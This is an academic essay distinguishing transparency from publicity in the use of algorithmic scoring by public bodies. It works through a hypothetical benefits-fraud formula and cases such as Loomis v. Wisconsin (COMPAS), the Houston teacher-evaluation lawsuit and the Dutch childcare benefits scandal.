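Cohen's own theory gives little support to a benefits office that uses his argument to claim that its staff are doing their honest best to select claims fairly and shouldn't be expected to prove it. He distinguished justice itself from "rules of regulation", the rules a society adopts to run its affairs. A rule for deciding whom to investigate is plainly a rule of regulation. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Constructivism (Chapter 7)* (2009) explains that on his view publicity and stability are proper considerations in choosing such rules, even though they are no part of what justice is.

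The office also has power that the husband lacks. *Political Liberalism, Ethos Justice, and Gender Equality* distinguishes justice in the legally coercive structure of society from justice in relations where citizens do not coerce one another. The wife can argue with her husband, refuse to do his share or leave, but a claimant who refuses to hand over her bank statements may lose the money she lives on. The office's mistakes harm her, while other people get most of the benefit of its checks. The reply that excuses vague duties when they impose little burden therefore does not excuse the office.

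The facts are also hidden for different reasons. Only the husband can feel his back, but a scoring system's weights and cut-off are in a file that the office could show to someone else. Even when a model is too complicated for anyone to follow, the office can check how often it was wrong and about whom.

Amsterdam's Smart Check shows why even genuine good faith is not enough. Staff adjusted the model to remove bias, but it then wrongly flagged women more often than men, and the city learned this only by measuring the results.

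Part of Cohen's objection still applies. No rule can fully specify how patiently an investigator should listen or how open-minded she should be about a file, and her manager cannot observe all of this. An office that required only conduct it could verify might count the letters its staff sent and ignore whether they treated people decently. Claimants have to rely on the staff's good faith for some of this conduct, but they do not have to rely on good faith for the formula that selected them.

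### The claimant and the conditions on public rules

The claimant in the invented example knows the office's three inputs (late forms, months at her address and household size) but not their weights or the cut-off. Rawls's conditions apply to principles of justice for a whole society, so applying them to one office's scoring rule stretches them. But he also described institutions in general as systems of rules whose participants know what the rules require, and a benefits office fits that description well enough.

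No one can tell from the inputs alone whether the scoring rule depends on ignorance. If the office hides the weights because claimants would game them, the rule works only while claimants don't know them, so it fails the condition. If the office hides them because a supplier claims a trade secret, the rule might work just as well if the weights were public. It would then pass the condition, even though claimants still would not know the weights and the office would still not be the kind of institution Rawls described.

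The formula clearly fails the requirement of definite and accessible rules. It is definite, since it either flags or does not flag each of the 10,000 claims, but the claimant has no access to it. She cannot tell from her five late forms whether four would have been acceptable, or whether moving house next year would get her investigated again. She knows her duties, which are to return her forms on time and report her circumstances truthfully, but she cannot find out how the office will treat her if she performs them.

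She also cannot check compliance. She can confirm that the office recorded her three numbers correctly, but not that it applied the same formula to everyone, or that it has a formula at all. Publishing the inputs does not allow an aggregate check either, because it does not show how many claims were flagged, what share of them turned out to contain errors, or how the results differed between groups. This is easier to fix than the lack of access to the rule, because the office could publish those figures without revealing the weights.

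Suppose the office published everything, and the claimant worked out that her late forms had put her over the cut-off while the size of her household had added a few points. She could predict her score and check the arithmetic, but she might still ask why household size should count against anyone. The office might answer that larger households have more changes of income to report, so their claims contain more mistakes. She could accept that reason or challenge it with evidence. If the office said only that the model had found a pattern, she would learn where the number came from but not why household size should count.

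## What transparency is, and how it differs from publicity

Naurin (2017), in *The Puzzle of Transparency Reforms in the Council of the EU*, calls an institution transparent if people can get the information they need to form opinions about what it does. The information only has to be available to those willing and able to look for it. An office that published its entire scoring formula would be transparent about it, even if nobody there could say why household size should count against a claimant.

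Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, distinguish transparency, which is a state of affairs, from openness, which is an attitude that only people and organisations can have. Edward Snowden's leaks made the NSA, an American surveillance agency, more transparent without making it more open. Rotterdam's accidental release of its training data had the same effect on a smaller scale. An office can also be open but have little to disclose, for instance because it never tested its model for bias.

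### From a Swedish law to AI principles

The demand for open government is much older than the current use of the term "transparency". In 1766 Sweden gave people the right to publish government documents. *AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024) links the law to new printing techniques and notes that most other governments long kept their papers secret. Government transparency spread from the middle of the twentieth century, as officials began to use computers and countries copied one another's policies. The end of the Cold War and the arrival of the internet also helped it spread. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) also points to the anti-corruption debates of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when reformers pressed companies as well as governments to disclose more.

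Starting in the 1980s, programmers in the free software and open source movements argued that people should share source code instead of treating it as private property. In the early 2000s, others extended the argument to scientific and government data. Their main claim was that sharing speeds up innovation, which has little to do with accountability.

Transparency in AI draws on both traditions. A 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues, which Aula and Erkkilä cite, found that it was the most popular principle in ethical frameworks for AI. It is popular partly because it can serve many purposes. Aula and Erkkilä note that citizens can appeal to transparency to resist a government's automated decisions, companies to transparent markets to resist regulation, and developers to openness to build products faster.

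Novak doubts that Kant is as clearly a founder of transparency as histories of the idea often suggest. Kant did not use the word. Some scholars cite his publicity test, others his defence of the public use of reason, and others his condemnation of secret treaties. The test does not require anyone to disclose anything, and Kevin Davis, whom Novak quotes, concludes that Kant permits "extreme degrees of secrecy and suppression in politics". Novak adds that modern campaigners for transparency in international bodies want to include as many affected groups and interests as possible, whereas Kant wanted people to set aside their particular interests and reason from a standpoint that anyone could share.

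Kant still has a place in this history. Novak accepts that Kant's ban on secret treaties anticipated the modern norm that states publish the treaties they sign. But that ban demands actual disclosure and is separate from the test that political philosophers usually cite. Christopher Hood, another scholar Novak discusses, traces transparency to three older ideas. Kant's insistence on frankness in public affairs belongs to only one of them. The other two are government by fixed rules and the belief that people can study society by the methods of natural science.

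### Four points of comparison

Publicity differs from transparency in what must be shown, who must see it, whether disclosure must actually happen, and whether anyone must understand the result.

An institution can be transparent about almost anything, including minutes, source code, salaries and error rates, but publicity concerns principles and reasons. Naurin uses a related distinction from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge. "Transparency in process" covers what decision-makers did, including how they negotiated and voted, and "transparency in rationale" covers the facts and reasons behind the decision.

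Naurin applies this distinction to the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states agree on laws. The Council has released thousands of documents and regularly broadcasts its deliberations on legislation, yet scholars have called it one of the most secretive legislatures in the world. Naurin argues that this is because it shows its process but hides its rationale. In a national parliament, committees usually bargain in private, but the majority then has to defend the result against opponents in open debate. In the Council, the discussion ends once ministers have a deal. The voting board usually shows consensus, even after years of hard bargaining. Nobody has to justify the outcome to a losing side, so someone who reads all the minutes may still not know why the ministers decided as they did.

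Transparency can be directed at anyone. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, distinguish transparency to the public from transparency to auditors, and argue that either can help make a public body accountable. Publicity, by contrast, is owed to the people subject to the power. If a benefits office showed everything to an auditor and nothing to claimants, the claimants would be no better able to judge its reasons unless the auditor reported to them.

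Transparency requires that information actually be available. An official can pass Kant's publicity test without disclosing anything, whereas Rawls wanted citizens to know the principles they live under. A policy that sits unread in a public archive is transparent, which is more than Kant's test requires but less than Rawls wanted.

On Naurin's definition, information can be transparent even if nobody understands it, as long as some people could. That is not enough for publicity, because people cannot judge a reason they cannot follow. Hayes and colleagues define transparency more strictly than Naurin does. They say it is always of something, for some audience and for some purpose, and they require the information to be available, accessible, understandable and relevant. For example, if a company refuses to show a civil society group its model for predicting reoffending, the information exists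 but the group cannot access it. An important fact is also hard to access if it is in a footnote that no web search finds.

By this stricter definition, Rotterdam's model file was transparent to an auditor but not to a mother facing a home visit. The definition brings transparency closer to publicity, but the two still differ, because an error rate can be easy to understand and relevant to a claimant's complaint without being a reason for anything the office does.

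### Published, noticed and answered for

Naurin also separates transparency from publicity, but by "publicity" he means that information has spread and that people outside the institution have taken it in. Kant and Rawls meant something else by the word, so "reception" is a less confusing name for Naurin's sense. Transparency makes reception more likely but cannot guarantee it. If an office posts its error rates on a page nobody visits, the public knows no more about its conduct than before.

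Naurin distinguishes both transparency and publicity from accountability, which Loi and Spielkamp break down into three elements: someone must be responsible for the decision, that person must be able and willing to reveal the reasons for it to someone entitled to ask, and there must be some sanction, which may be a legal penalty or only blame.

Information can reach people and still have no effect. Fox (2007), in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, observes that transparency works through shame, so people who feel none may have little to fear from exposure. Robodebt continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against it. The officials who ran it had enough information about its legality, and disclosing more to them would have changed nothing.

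Loi and Spielkamp describe a public servant who uses software to rank job applicants. Her managers strongly encourage her to use it, give her little time and have not trained her properly. She does not know that the software is unsuited to the post being filled. If a rejected applicant asks why she relied on the ranking, she can honestly reply that it was the fairest and most accurate method available to her. Loi and Spielkamp conclude that no reasonable person should be satisfied with this answer. Her managers and the software's developer could give a better one, but they may not owe the applicant any explanation.

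This case complicates the contrast between information and reasons, because officials can give good reasons only if they have good information. Publicity towards the applicant therefore depends on the developer being transparent with the office.

### Disclosure without communication

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has criticised transparency as a matter of releasing information, whether or not anybody receives it. In *Accountability, trust and informed consent in medical practice and research* (2004), she asked whether duties to be transparent merely require disclosure and so overlook the need for genuine communication. An office discloses a document by releasing it, but communicates only if the people it is addressing can follow what it tells them.

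Online privacy notices are a familiar example. Companies publish long statements about the data they collect, and websites ask visitors to consent to cookies. Larsson and colleagues report that, according to several studies, most consumers do not understand these notices, and that the amount of information leads people to ignore it. A company may therefore disclose everything the law requires without its customers learning anything.

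O'Neill also argued, in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, that transparency can make people less honest. If head teachers and employers know that others will read their references, they may write bland, uninformative ones. Nguyen (2021), in *Transparency is Surveillance*, extends this argument to experts. If experts have to account for their work to people who do not share their expertise, they may conceal their actual reasons and invent others for the public.

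Nguyen's objection is to transparency, but it seems to be a bigger problem for publicity, because an official giving reasons has a motive to please readers, whereas a source file isn't written to please them. For example, a fraud investigator might open a case on the kind of hunch that has served her well for 20 years, then write in the case file that the figures looked inconsistent.

One possible reply is that the public needs good reasons for a decision, not a record of what officials were thinking. Mark Warren and Jane Mansbridge, whom Novak quotes, take this view of negotiated agreements. They think negotiators may bargain in private and need not disclose their actual motives, provided they publish the best reasons for and against the result. This works fairly well for a treaty, since citizens can read the text and judge whether the reasons support it.

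Publicity works less well for a benefits office, because claimants cannot easily see whether its rule does what the stated reason implies. Robodebt had a respectable public reason, but it demanded money from people who owed nothing. An auditor therefore has to compare the rule with the reason. If the rule is written in software, the auditor can use past claims to check the office's reason for counting household size, and can also check how much weight the formula gives that input. An investigator's hunch cannot be tested this way.

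O'Neill's evidence about trust is less conclusive than her argument about communication. In *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication* (2006), she noted that many British institutions had faced new transparency requirements over the previous 15 years and that people now seemed to trust them less. She considered several explanations: transparency might not make institutions trustworthy, it might make them trustworthy without making people trust them, or the evidence that trust had declined might be misleading. Much else changed in Britain over those years, so a decline in trust does not show that transparency caused it.

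### Each without the other

The Rotterdam system is an example of information without reasons. The journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained more information than almost any transparency law would give them, and could work out how much a person's score changed if she spoke a different language. But they could not learn from the files why speaking that language should make an investigation more appropriate. A weight records how strong a pattern was in old cases without justifying its use. To get a justification, the journalists would have had to ask the people who decided to include language as an input.

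Reasons can also reach the people who need them when outsiders see almost nothing. Suppose a family court sits in private to decide whether a child should live with her mother or her grandmother. The judge gives both women a written decision that sets out the legal test, the facts she found and why the grandmother's argument failed, and either can appeal. A reporter would learn nothing about the hearing, but the people subject to the decision know the principle behind it and can contest how it was applied to them. The secrecy also has a reason that everyone can accept, which is to protect the child.

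This arrangement depends on some transparency elsewhere. The statute has to be public, and someone other than the two women has to be able to check whether judges apply it consistently, perhaps from anonymised decisions or the appeal courts. If all case records were secret, a judge could give each family careful reasons and still favour richer families overall, and no family could tell. Publicity is therefore easier to maintain when a single hearing is closed than when the whole court system is.

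A powerful office can be transparent about a rule that nobody should accept. Suppose it announces that it will investigate claimants in one district twice as often as those elsewhere, and publishes the number of visits so that anyone can confirm it follows the rule. When residents ask why, it replies that it does not have to say. The office has hidden no facts about its conduct, and it loses nothing by announcing the rule, just as a dictator loses nothing by announcing that he will jail his critics.

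The office has not met the demand for publicity because it has given no reason. If it then admitted that its reason was that the district had voted against the government, residents could assess that reason and would rightly judge it a bad one. The rule would still fail Rawls's requirement of public reason, since no one could reasonably expect the residents to accept it. Weaker versions of publicity require only that people be able to identify and assess the reason, so they would make this injustice easier to see without ruling it out.

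### Where to draw the line

Theorists disagree about how to separate transparency from publicity. Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari distinguish them by the role in which citizens need each. On their view, transparency gives citizens access to government information so that they can take part in making the law, and publicity gives people subject to the law access to the reasons for decisions about them. A claimant would need transparency when she votes on benefits policy and publicity when the benefits office investigates her.

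The two roles are hard to keep apart in practice. Beckman and his co-authors accept that officials partly make the law as they apply it, because they have to fill gaps in statutes. An office that sets the cut-off for its scoring system decides how many innocent people it will investigate, and parliament may never have discussed the number. Voters have as much reason as claimants to ask why the office chose it.

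Lazar thinks that officials owe publicity first to the political community as a whole, which has to be able to tell whether those who govern are using their power legitimately. Even a clear private letter to each claimant would not be enough for him. Beckman and his co-authors also want reasons to reach relevant third parties, so he and they disagree mainly about whose claim is more basic. The disagreement would matter to an office that could afford either individual explanations or a thorough public account of its rule, but not both.

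Other writers place publicity inside transparency. Hayes and colleagues describe a scheme by Loi, Ferrario and Viganò in which one kind of transparency concerns a system's goal and the reasons for thinking that goal worthwhile. Naurin's "transparency in rationale" similarly includes reasons among the things an institution can reveal. This approach is simple, and it lets campaigners demand reasons under laws and policies that already mention transparency. But an office with a single duty of transparency can release many files, leave out the reasons and still claim to have been transparent.

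If reasons can count as a kind of information, the distinction between transparency and publicity may seem merely verbal. Novak reports that eighteenth-century writers did not really distinguish the two concepts, which gives this objection some support. "Publicity" is also a confusing term today because in business it usually means promotion. Edwards (2020), in *Transparency, Publicity, Democracy, and Markets*, describes it as a strategic activity motivated mainly by self-interest.

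Whatever words people use, the office faces two demands that call for different work. It can tell the claimant how much household size counted by looking up the weight, but to tell her why household size should count, it has to find evidence that it is a fair and useful sign of mistakes. If there is none, the office should stop using it. The grounds for refusing also differ. The office might withhold the exact weights because fraudsters could exploit them or because a supplier claims them as a trade secret, but neither concern normally prevents it from explaining why it considers household size at all.

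The distinction between transparency and publicity matters less for systems with hand-written rules, because a published rule and its explanation can easily fit in the same document. With a learned model, an office could publish every parameter and still not have begun to explain the model's decisions.

### Experiments on access and explanation

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested how far people's trust depended on an algorithm being accessible and how far on it being explained. Accessibility covered both public access to the code and outside experts' ability to analyse it. The two scenarios were a refused visa application, where officials have little discretion, and suspected welfare fraud, where they have much more.

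Explainability had the larger effect on trust. Part of transparency's effect on trust in the algorithm also carried over to the human official who made the decision. The effects differed between the two scenarios, so a result about visas may be a poor guide to how people react to a fraud investigation. Grimmelikhuijsen concluded that access alone is not enough to foster trust.

Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as "mixed". Explanations again increased trust, which suggests that this finding holds across cultures, but access also mattered. The evidence that explanations help is therefore stronger than the evidence that people care little about access.

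Neither study quite tests publicity, because an explanation of how an algorithm reached a decision may leave out why anyone should accept the rule it used. Trust is also a doubtful measure of success. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on algorithms that the police use to make recommendations to the public. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested explanations that told people specifically how to get the result they wanted. The researchers concluded that explanations in any form increased trust, and suggested that people may be responding to the government's visible effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

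If that is right, an office could gain trust with an explanation that gives people no useful information. Publicity is supposed to help people judge the reasons, so when the reasons are bad, a successful explanation should reduce trust. A better experiment would give good reasons to some participants and poor ones to others, then measure whether they could tell the difference.

Research on government transparency in general also gives little reason to expect a simple effect. *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy* (De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2014) called the common belief in a straightforward positive link between transparency and legitimacy "naïve" and found the effects of transparency reforms hard to predict.

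The choice of participants matters too. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research on what benefit recipients think of AI in welfare decisions. People who did not receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers rewarded them for realistic estimates. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not overcome recipients' basic rejection of the technology. An experiment that asks the general public to imagine being suspected of welfare fraud may therefore record more trust than real claimants would feel.

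## Visible inputs and hidden workings

The claimant in the invented example knows the three facts that the benefits office's system received about her: five late forms, 12 months at her address and a household of two. She can have a wrong number corrected, and she can object to the office considering a particular fact at all. If the list had included her nationality, she could have complained without knowing how many points it added, because she would want it to add none.

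Most objections are less simple. Counting household size might be reasonable in one formula and unfair in another, so she would need to know how the system uses it.

### Two rules that fit the same facts

Let L be the number of late forms, M the months at the address and H the number of people in the household. Suppose the office uses one of these rules:

- Rule A flags a claim when 40 + 6L − 0.5M + 4H is at least 70.
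- Rule B flags a claim when L × H is at least 10.

The claimant scores 40 + 30 − 6 + 8 = 72 under Rule A and 5 × 2 = 10 under Rule B, so both rules flag her. Another family of five have returned two forms late and have also lived at their address for 12 months. They score 40 + 12 − 6 + 20 = 66 under Rule A, which does not flag them, and 2 × 5 = 10 under Rule B, which does.

The claimant sees the same things whichever rule the office uses, so she cannot tell from her own case which one it is. Raising the 40 in Rule A to 41 would produce a third rule that also flags her, and there are endless others.

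The table shows how many late forms each rule requires to flag a household that has been at its address for 12 months.

| People in household | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |

Both rules give the same results for a household of two. Even if the office told her that she would have passed with four late forms, that counterfactual explanation would fit both rules.

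Yet the two rules give her different grounds for objection. Rule A favors people who stay at one address, and would have let her through if she had lived at hers for 17 months. If she had moved to escape a violent partner, she would have a strong objection to it. Under Rule B that objection would be irrelevant, because the address makes no difference. She might instead ask why a late form from a couple should count twice as much as one from a person living alone. An outsider who could submit invented claims and see the results would soon tell the rules apart, but the claimant has only her own claim.

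### Stand-ins and like cases

An input that seems neutral can have the same effect as a forbidden one. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses the term "proxy" for a feature that is correlated with something else, such as a postal code, which may be correlated with nationality or ethnicity.

Months at the current address could be a proxy for nationality, since new arrivals in a country cannot have lived anywhere in it for long. Suppose two couples each have four late forms, but one couple arrived from abroad two months ago and the other has been at the same address for a year. Rule A gives the newcomers 71 and the settled couple 66, so it flags only the newcomers. Rule B gives both couples 8 and flags neither. If the newcomers saw "months at address" on the list of inputs, they might suspect that the office was treating foreigners more harshly, but they would have grounds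 for that suspicion only under Rule A.

Publishing the formula would not fully show whether an input works as a proxy, because that also depends on who the claimants are. If foreign claimants moved house no more often than anyone else, Rule A's treatment of recent movers would not single them out. To find out, somebody would have to compare the formula with data about the people it scores.

The claimant also cannot tell whether the office treats like cases alike, because the rule determines which cases are alike. Rule B gives her and the family of five the same score, while Rule A puts them six points apart, on opposite sides of the cut-off. If she learned that nobody had investigated the family, she could not tell whether the office was using Rule A or whether it was using Rule B and a clerk had let them off.

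### Why workings stay hidden

An office may refuse to reveal the workings of its system, or it may be unable to explain them. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and an opacity that comes from the nature of machine learning and the scale on which it operates. Beckman and his co-authors count five kinds:

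- Legal opacity comes from property rights, such as a supplier's trade secrets.
- Sociological opacity arises because politicians, officials and journalists know too little about machine learning to judge it.
- Observational opacity means that nobody can read what a neural network is doing from the numbers stored in it, so people have to judge it by its performance.
- Theoretical opacity means that researchers cannot fully explain why the methods work so well.
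- Psychological opacity means that systems fail in ways people do not expect. For example, altering a few pixels, too slightly for anyone to notice, can change what a system recognises in a picture.

Legal opacity is a form of what Burrell calls secrecy, and sociological opacity is close to what she calls technical illiteracy. The other three kinds are aspects of the opacity she attributes to machine learning itself. Beckman and his co-authors stress that the kinds reinforce one another. For example, a model may do well on test data but badly on real people, and secrecy makes outsiders less likely to notice.

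Disclosure ends secrecy but does less about the other causes of opacity. If the office published Rule A, the claimant could check her score in a minute. But an office can publish only what it has, and a supplier may withhold the formula from its customers as well as the public.

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) point out in *Reclaiming transparency* that lawyers, academics and campaign groups can interpret published documents for citizens who lack expertise, and can use them to check official accounts. They worry that policy-makers have begun to treat explanation as a substitute for disclosure. The office or its supplier then decides what to say about the system, and outsiders don't have the material to test that account. They consider disclosure necessary but not sufficient.

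Complexity is harder to fix. Lazar distinguishes it from the difficulty of understanding any single model. His example is a social media platform, which combines human moderators, design choices and several kinds of software in a system too large for one person to follow. Publishing all the parts would let different specialists examine each of them, but perhaps nobody could explain the whole. Rotterdam's fraud model has the same problem on a smaller scale, since nobody can follow all 500 of its decision trees at once, although anyone can follow a single tree.

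Some models remain hard to understand even for the people who made them. Under Rule A, another late form always adds six points, but in a learned model it might raise one person's score, lower another's and leave a third's unchanged, depending on hundreds of other facts. Lazar notes that such models can contain sudden jumps and reversals that people find hard to understand. Disclosure gives outsiders all the numbers but not an understanding of them, although it does let them run tests.

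This last difficulty affects fewer systems than general statements about machine learning suggest, because an office can choose a more readable type of model, as Amsterdam did. An office that says nobody can explain its model should therefore have to say why it chose that model.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the internal parts of a trained network do. Lazar acknowledged that they had made interesting advances, but thought that even experts could not say why a particular network worked. That judgement could soon be out of date, but even complete success would only make the models themselves understandable. Researchers still could not study a network that its owner would not release, and a claimant would still depend on someone to pass on their findings. Such success would also have done little for the people in two American court cases, who could not examine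 the workings because these belonged to a company.

### Loomis and the 21 answers

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerns a man whom prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS rated Loomis from one to ten on three scales, for pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending, and he scored as high risk on all three.

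The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed sentences totaling six years in prison and five years under supervision.

Loomis could see the report's 21 questions and the answers recorded for him, including that he had 12 earlier arrests and that the authorities had returned him to custody at least five times while he was on parole. But Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he therefore could not check whether the score was accurate, and that this violated his constitutional right to due process, which in Wisconsin includes a right to be sentenced on accurate information.

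The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Loomis had been able to verify the answers and to argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong, and that he and the judge had seen the same copy of the risk assessment. This left Loomis in much the same position as the claimant. If he had 11 arrests rather than 12, he could prove it, but he could not find out whether one fewer arrest would have mattered.

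Loomis could not see all the inputs, either. The 21 answers covered only the data about him, but COMPAS produces its scores by comparing a defendant with a group of other people. David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, testified that the sentencing court did not know whether that group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The argument over gender shows that the effect of a known input can depend on how the system uses it. Both sides agreed that COMPAS took gender into account. Loomis said that it counted being male as a sign of risk. The State said that COMPAS gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Men reoffend more often on average, so counting maleness as a risk would raise his score, while comparing him only with other men might lower it by making his record look less unusual. Because the method was secret, the two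 sides could not agree on which account was right.

The court still approved the use of gender, because a tool that ignored it would misjudge both men and women. That reasoning supports using gender in some way, but hardly justifies the particular way Northpointe chose. The court also noted that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender, and that he had not brought a separate constitutional claim for equal protection.

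The score's supposedly small role in the sentence decided the case. The judge said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given it "little or no weight". For future cases, the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised the question of bias against minorities.

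The court expected these warnings to help judges decide how much to rely on a score, but it is not clear how they could. A judge who learns that the weights are secret knows to be cautious, but not whether the score in front of her is too high, too low or about right.

The Supreme Court justices were not much better informed. Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. She thought the court was wrong to refuse a brief from Northpointe, because it "needed all the help it could get." She also cited an analysis by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues, which found that a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests performed as well as COMPAS. If that is right, the State could have used a formula short enough to print in the report. Freeman (2016) argues in *Algorithmic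 Injustice* that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process.

### Houston's teachers and everyone else's data

*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a 2017 case in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, also involved a company's trade secrets, but here the people affected had more success. From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with software from the company SAS. The software compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the average progress across the state, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 received the lowest of five ratings.

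As a simplified example, suppose a teacher's pupils progressed three points less than the state average. With a standard error of 1.4 she would score −2.14 and get the lowest rating, but with a standard error of 1.6 she would score −1.88 and get the one above it. She could not work out from her own pupils' marks alone which rating was correct. According to Education Week (2017), the teachers' union also objected that the method put some groups of teachers at risk of lower scores, including those who taught high-achieving pupils or children still learning English. A teacher in one of these groups could not check whether that explained her rating.

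The district had made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and wanted to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Teachers received only general descriptions of the method, a guide to reading their reports, and a list of their pupils showing how much of each pupil's teaching the district attributed to the teacher. SAS would not show its code even to the district, which neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to check them. An expert for the teachers had far more access than any teacher would get, but still could not reproduce the scores.

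The teachers could not even count on having a mistake corrected. The district told them it could not recalculate one person's score alone. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. The court concluded from this that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind all the others. The list of her pupils was therefore a much smaller part of the inputs than it appeared.

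The court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have the samples tested independently, and an appeals court had ruled that this denied them due process. The Texas court thought teachers likewise needed a chance to test the accuracy of their scores, but it did not think SAS had to disclose its trade secrets. If a public body's secret algorithm could not be reconciled with due process, the remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

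This decision let the teachers' claim go forward, but the case never reached a final judgment. The district settled in October 2017. It agreed to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal fees, as reported in American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, claimed that the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

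The teachers lost another important part of the case, their argument that the scores bore no rational relation to the aim of employing effective teachers. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas rejected it because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with pupils' progress in tests. The court was prepared to protect the teachers' ability to check the calculation, but not to consider whether it was a good reason to dismiss anyone, so in the terms used earlier they came close to winning transparency without publicity.

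Houston's school district argued, much as Wisconsin had, that the score was only one factor in the decision. The Texas court did not believe this because the district's own written targets told managers to remove teachers with low scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court largely accepted the sentencing judge's account of his own reasoning. An official may sincerely but wrongly believe that a score made no difference, so written policies and records of past decisions are probably better evidence of how much it counted. Neither ruling binds courts elsewhere, and European judgments on similar conflicts rest on data protection law.

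### When the inputs are hidden too

Dutch parents in the childcare benefits scandal had less information than Loomis. The tax authorities used a learning algorithm to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) blames the system for false accusations of fraud against tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, mostly on low incomes and disproportionately from ethnic minorities. Busuioc and colleagues list bankruptcies, lasting damage to mental health and thousands of children taken into foster care among the consequences of the scandal, which also brought down the government.

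When people tried to challenge the system, officials said they could not access the algorithm's inputs. Some reportedly justified decisions by pointing to the algorithm's output. A parent could not correct a wrong fact because she did not know which facts the system had used, and the officials could not correct it for her.

One input to the tax office's algorithm was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). Amnesty found that the algorithm gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. People can object to such an input without knowing its exact weight, so a plain list of inputs could have exposed the problem much earlier. The dispute over such systems has continued in the Netherlands, where NL Times (2026) reported in May that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk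 of discrimination.

A list of inputs would have been less useful if the tax authorities had used postal codes instead of nationality. A parent could have confirmed that her postal code was correct, but only someone with the model and data about other applicants could have told her whether it was a proxy for her nationality.

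## Why hidden workings are said to undermine legitimate authority

The Dutch parents had an obvious complaint, because the fraud accusations against them were false. It is less obvious whether people have a complaint when a hidden system is right about them. Suppose the benefits office in the invented example flags the claimant, and its investigator finds proof that she failed to report some income and owes the money. Some philosophers think the office may still have done something wrong by using its power over her in a way it had no right to.

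An office that uses an algorithm with hidden workings is said to lack legitimacy. Authority is legitimate if the people who hold it are morally entitled to it, whatever the public believes. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, point out that Enron and Volkswagen had good reputations until their misconduct became known. Experiments on how much people trust an algorithm therefore cannot show whether an office is entitled to use it.

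### Fining a sports car

Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari write about the courts and agencies that apply the law, and leave aside the legislatures that make it. They assume that people are morally bound to comply with a legitimate decision even if they think it mistaken. Their argument against learned models has four premises:

1. Courts and agencies have authority because they carry out what a democratic legislature has decided and protect citizens' standing as equals.
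2. People can tell whether a decision does this only if it rests on reasons that connect the law with the facts of the case, and if the person affected and others with a stake in it can find out those reasons.
3. A learned model sorts people by their statistical likeness to people in past cases, and likeness is not a reason of that kind.
4. Because the model is opaque, people often cannot find out even which likeness it relied on.

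It follows that a decision fails the test of democratic legitimacy if a learned model determines it.

The premise about authority, which comes from Christiano, is fairly modest. But it leaves a gap, because a legislature could itself order an agency to use a learned model. The agency would then be doing what the legislature wanted, and any objection would have to rest on citizens' equal standing.

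Beckman and his co-authors support the premise about likeness with an example. The police may fine a motorist if they can show that she was speeding, but not on the grounds that she drives a sports car and sports cars are statistically associated with speeding. Such a fine would be wrong even if she had been speeding, just as a judge who convicts by tossing a coin acts wrongly even when the defendant is guilty.

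A speed gun's reading depends on how fast this car was going, even if the police's trust in the gun also rests on statistics about its accuracy in tests. The car would still be a sports car if it had been parked all day. A benefits office can likewise ask whether its evidence depends on what the claimant did. Her household, for example, would have two people in it whether or not she reported her income honestly.

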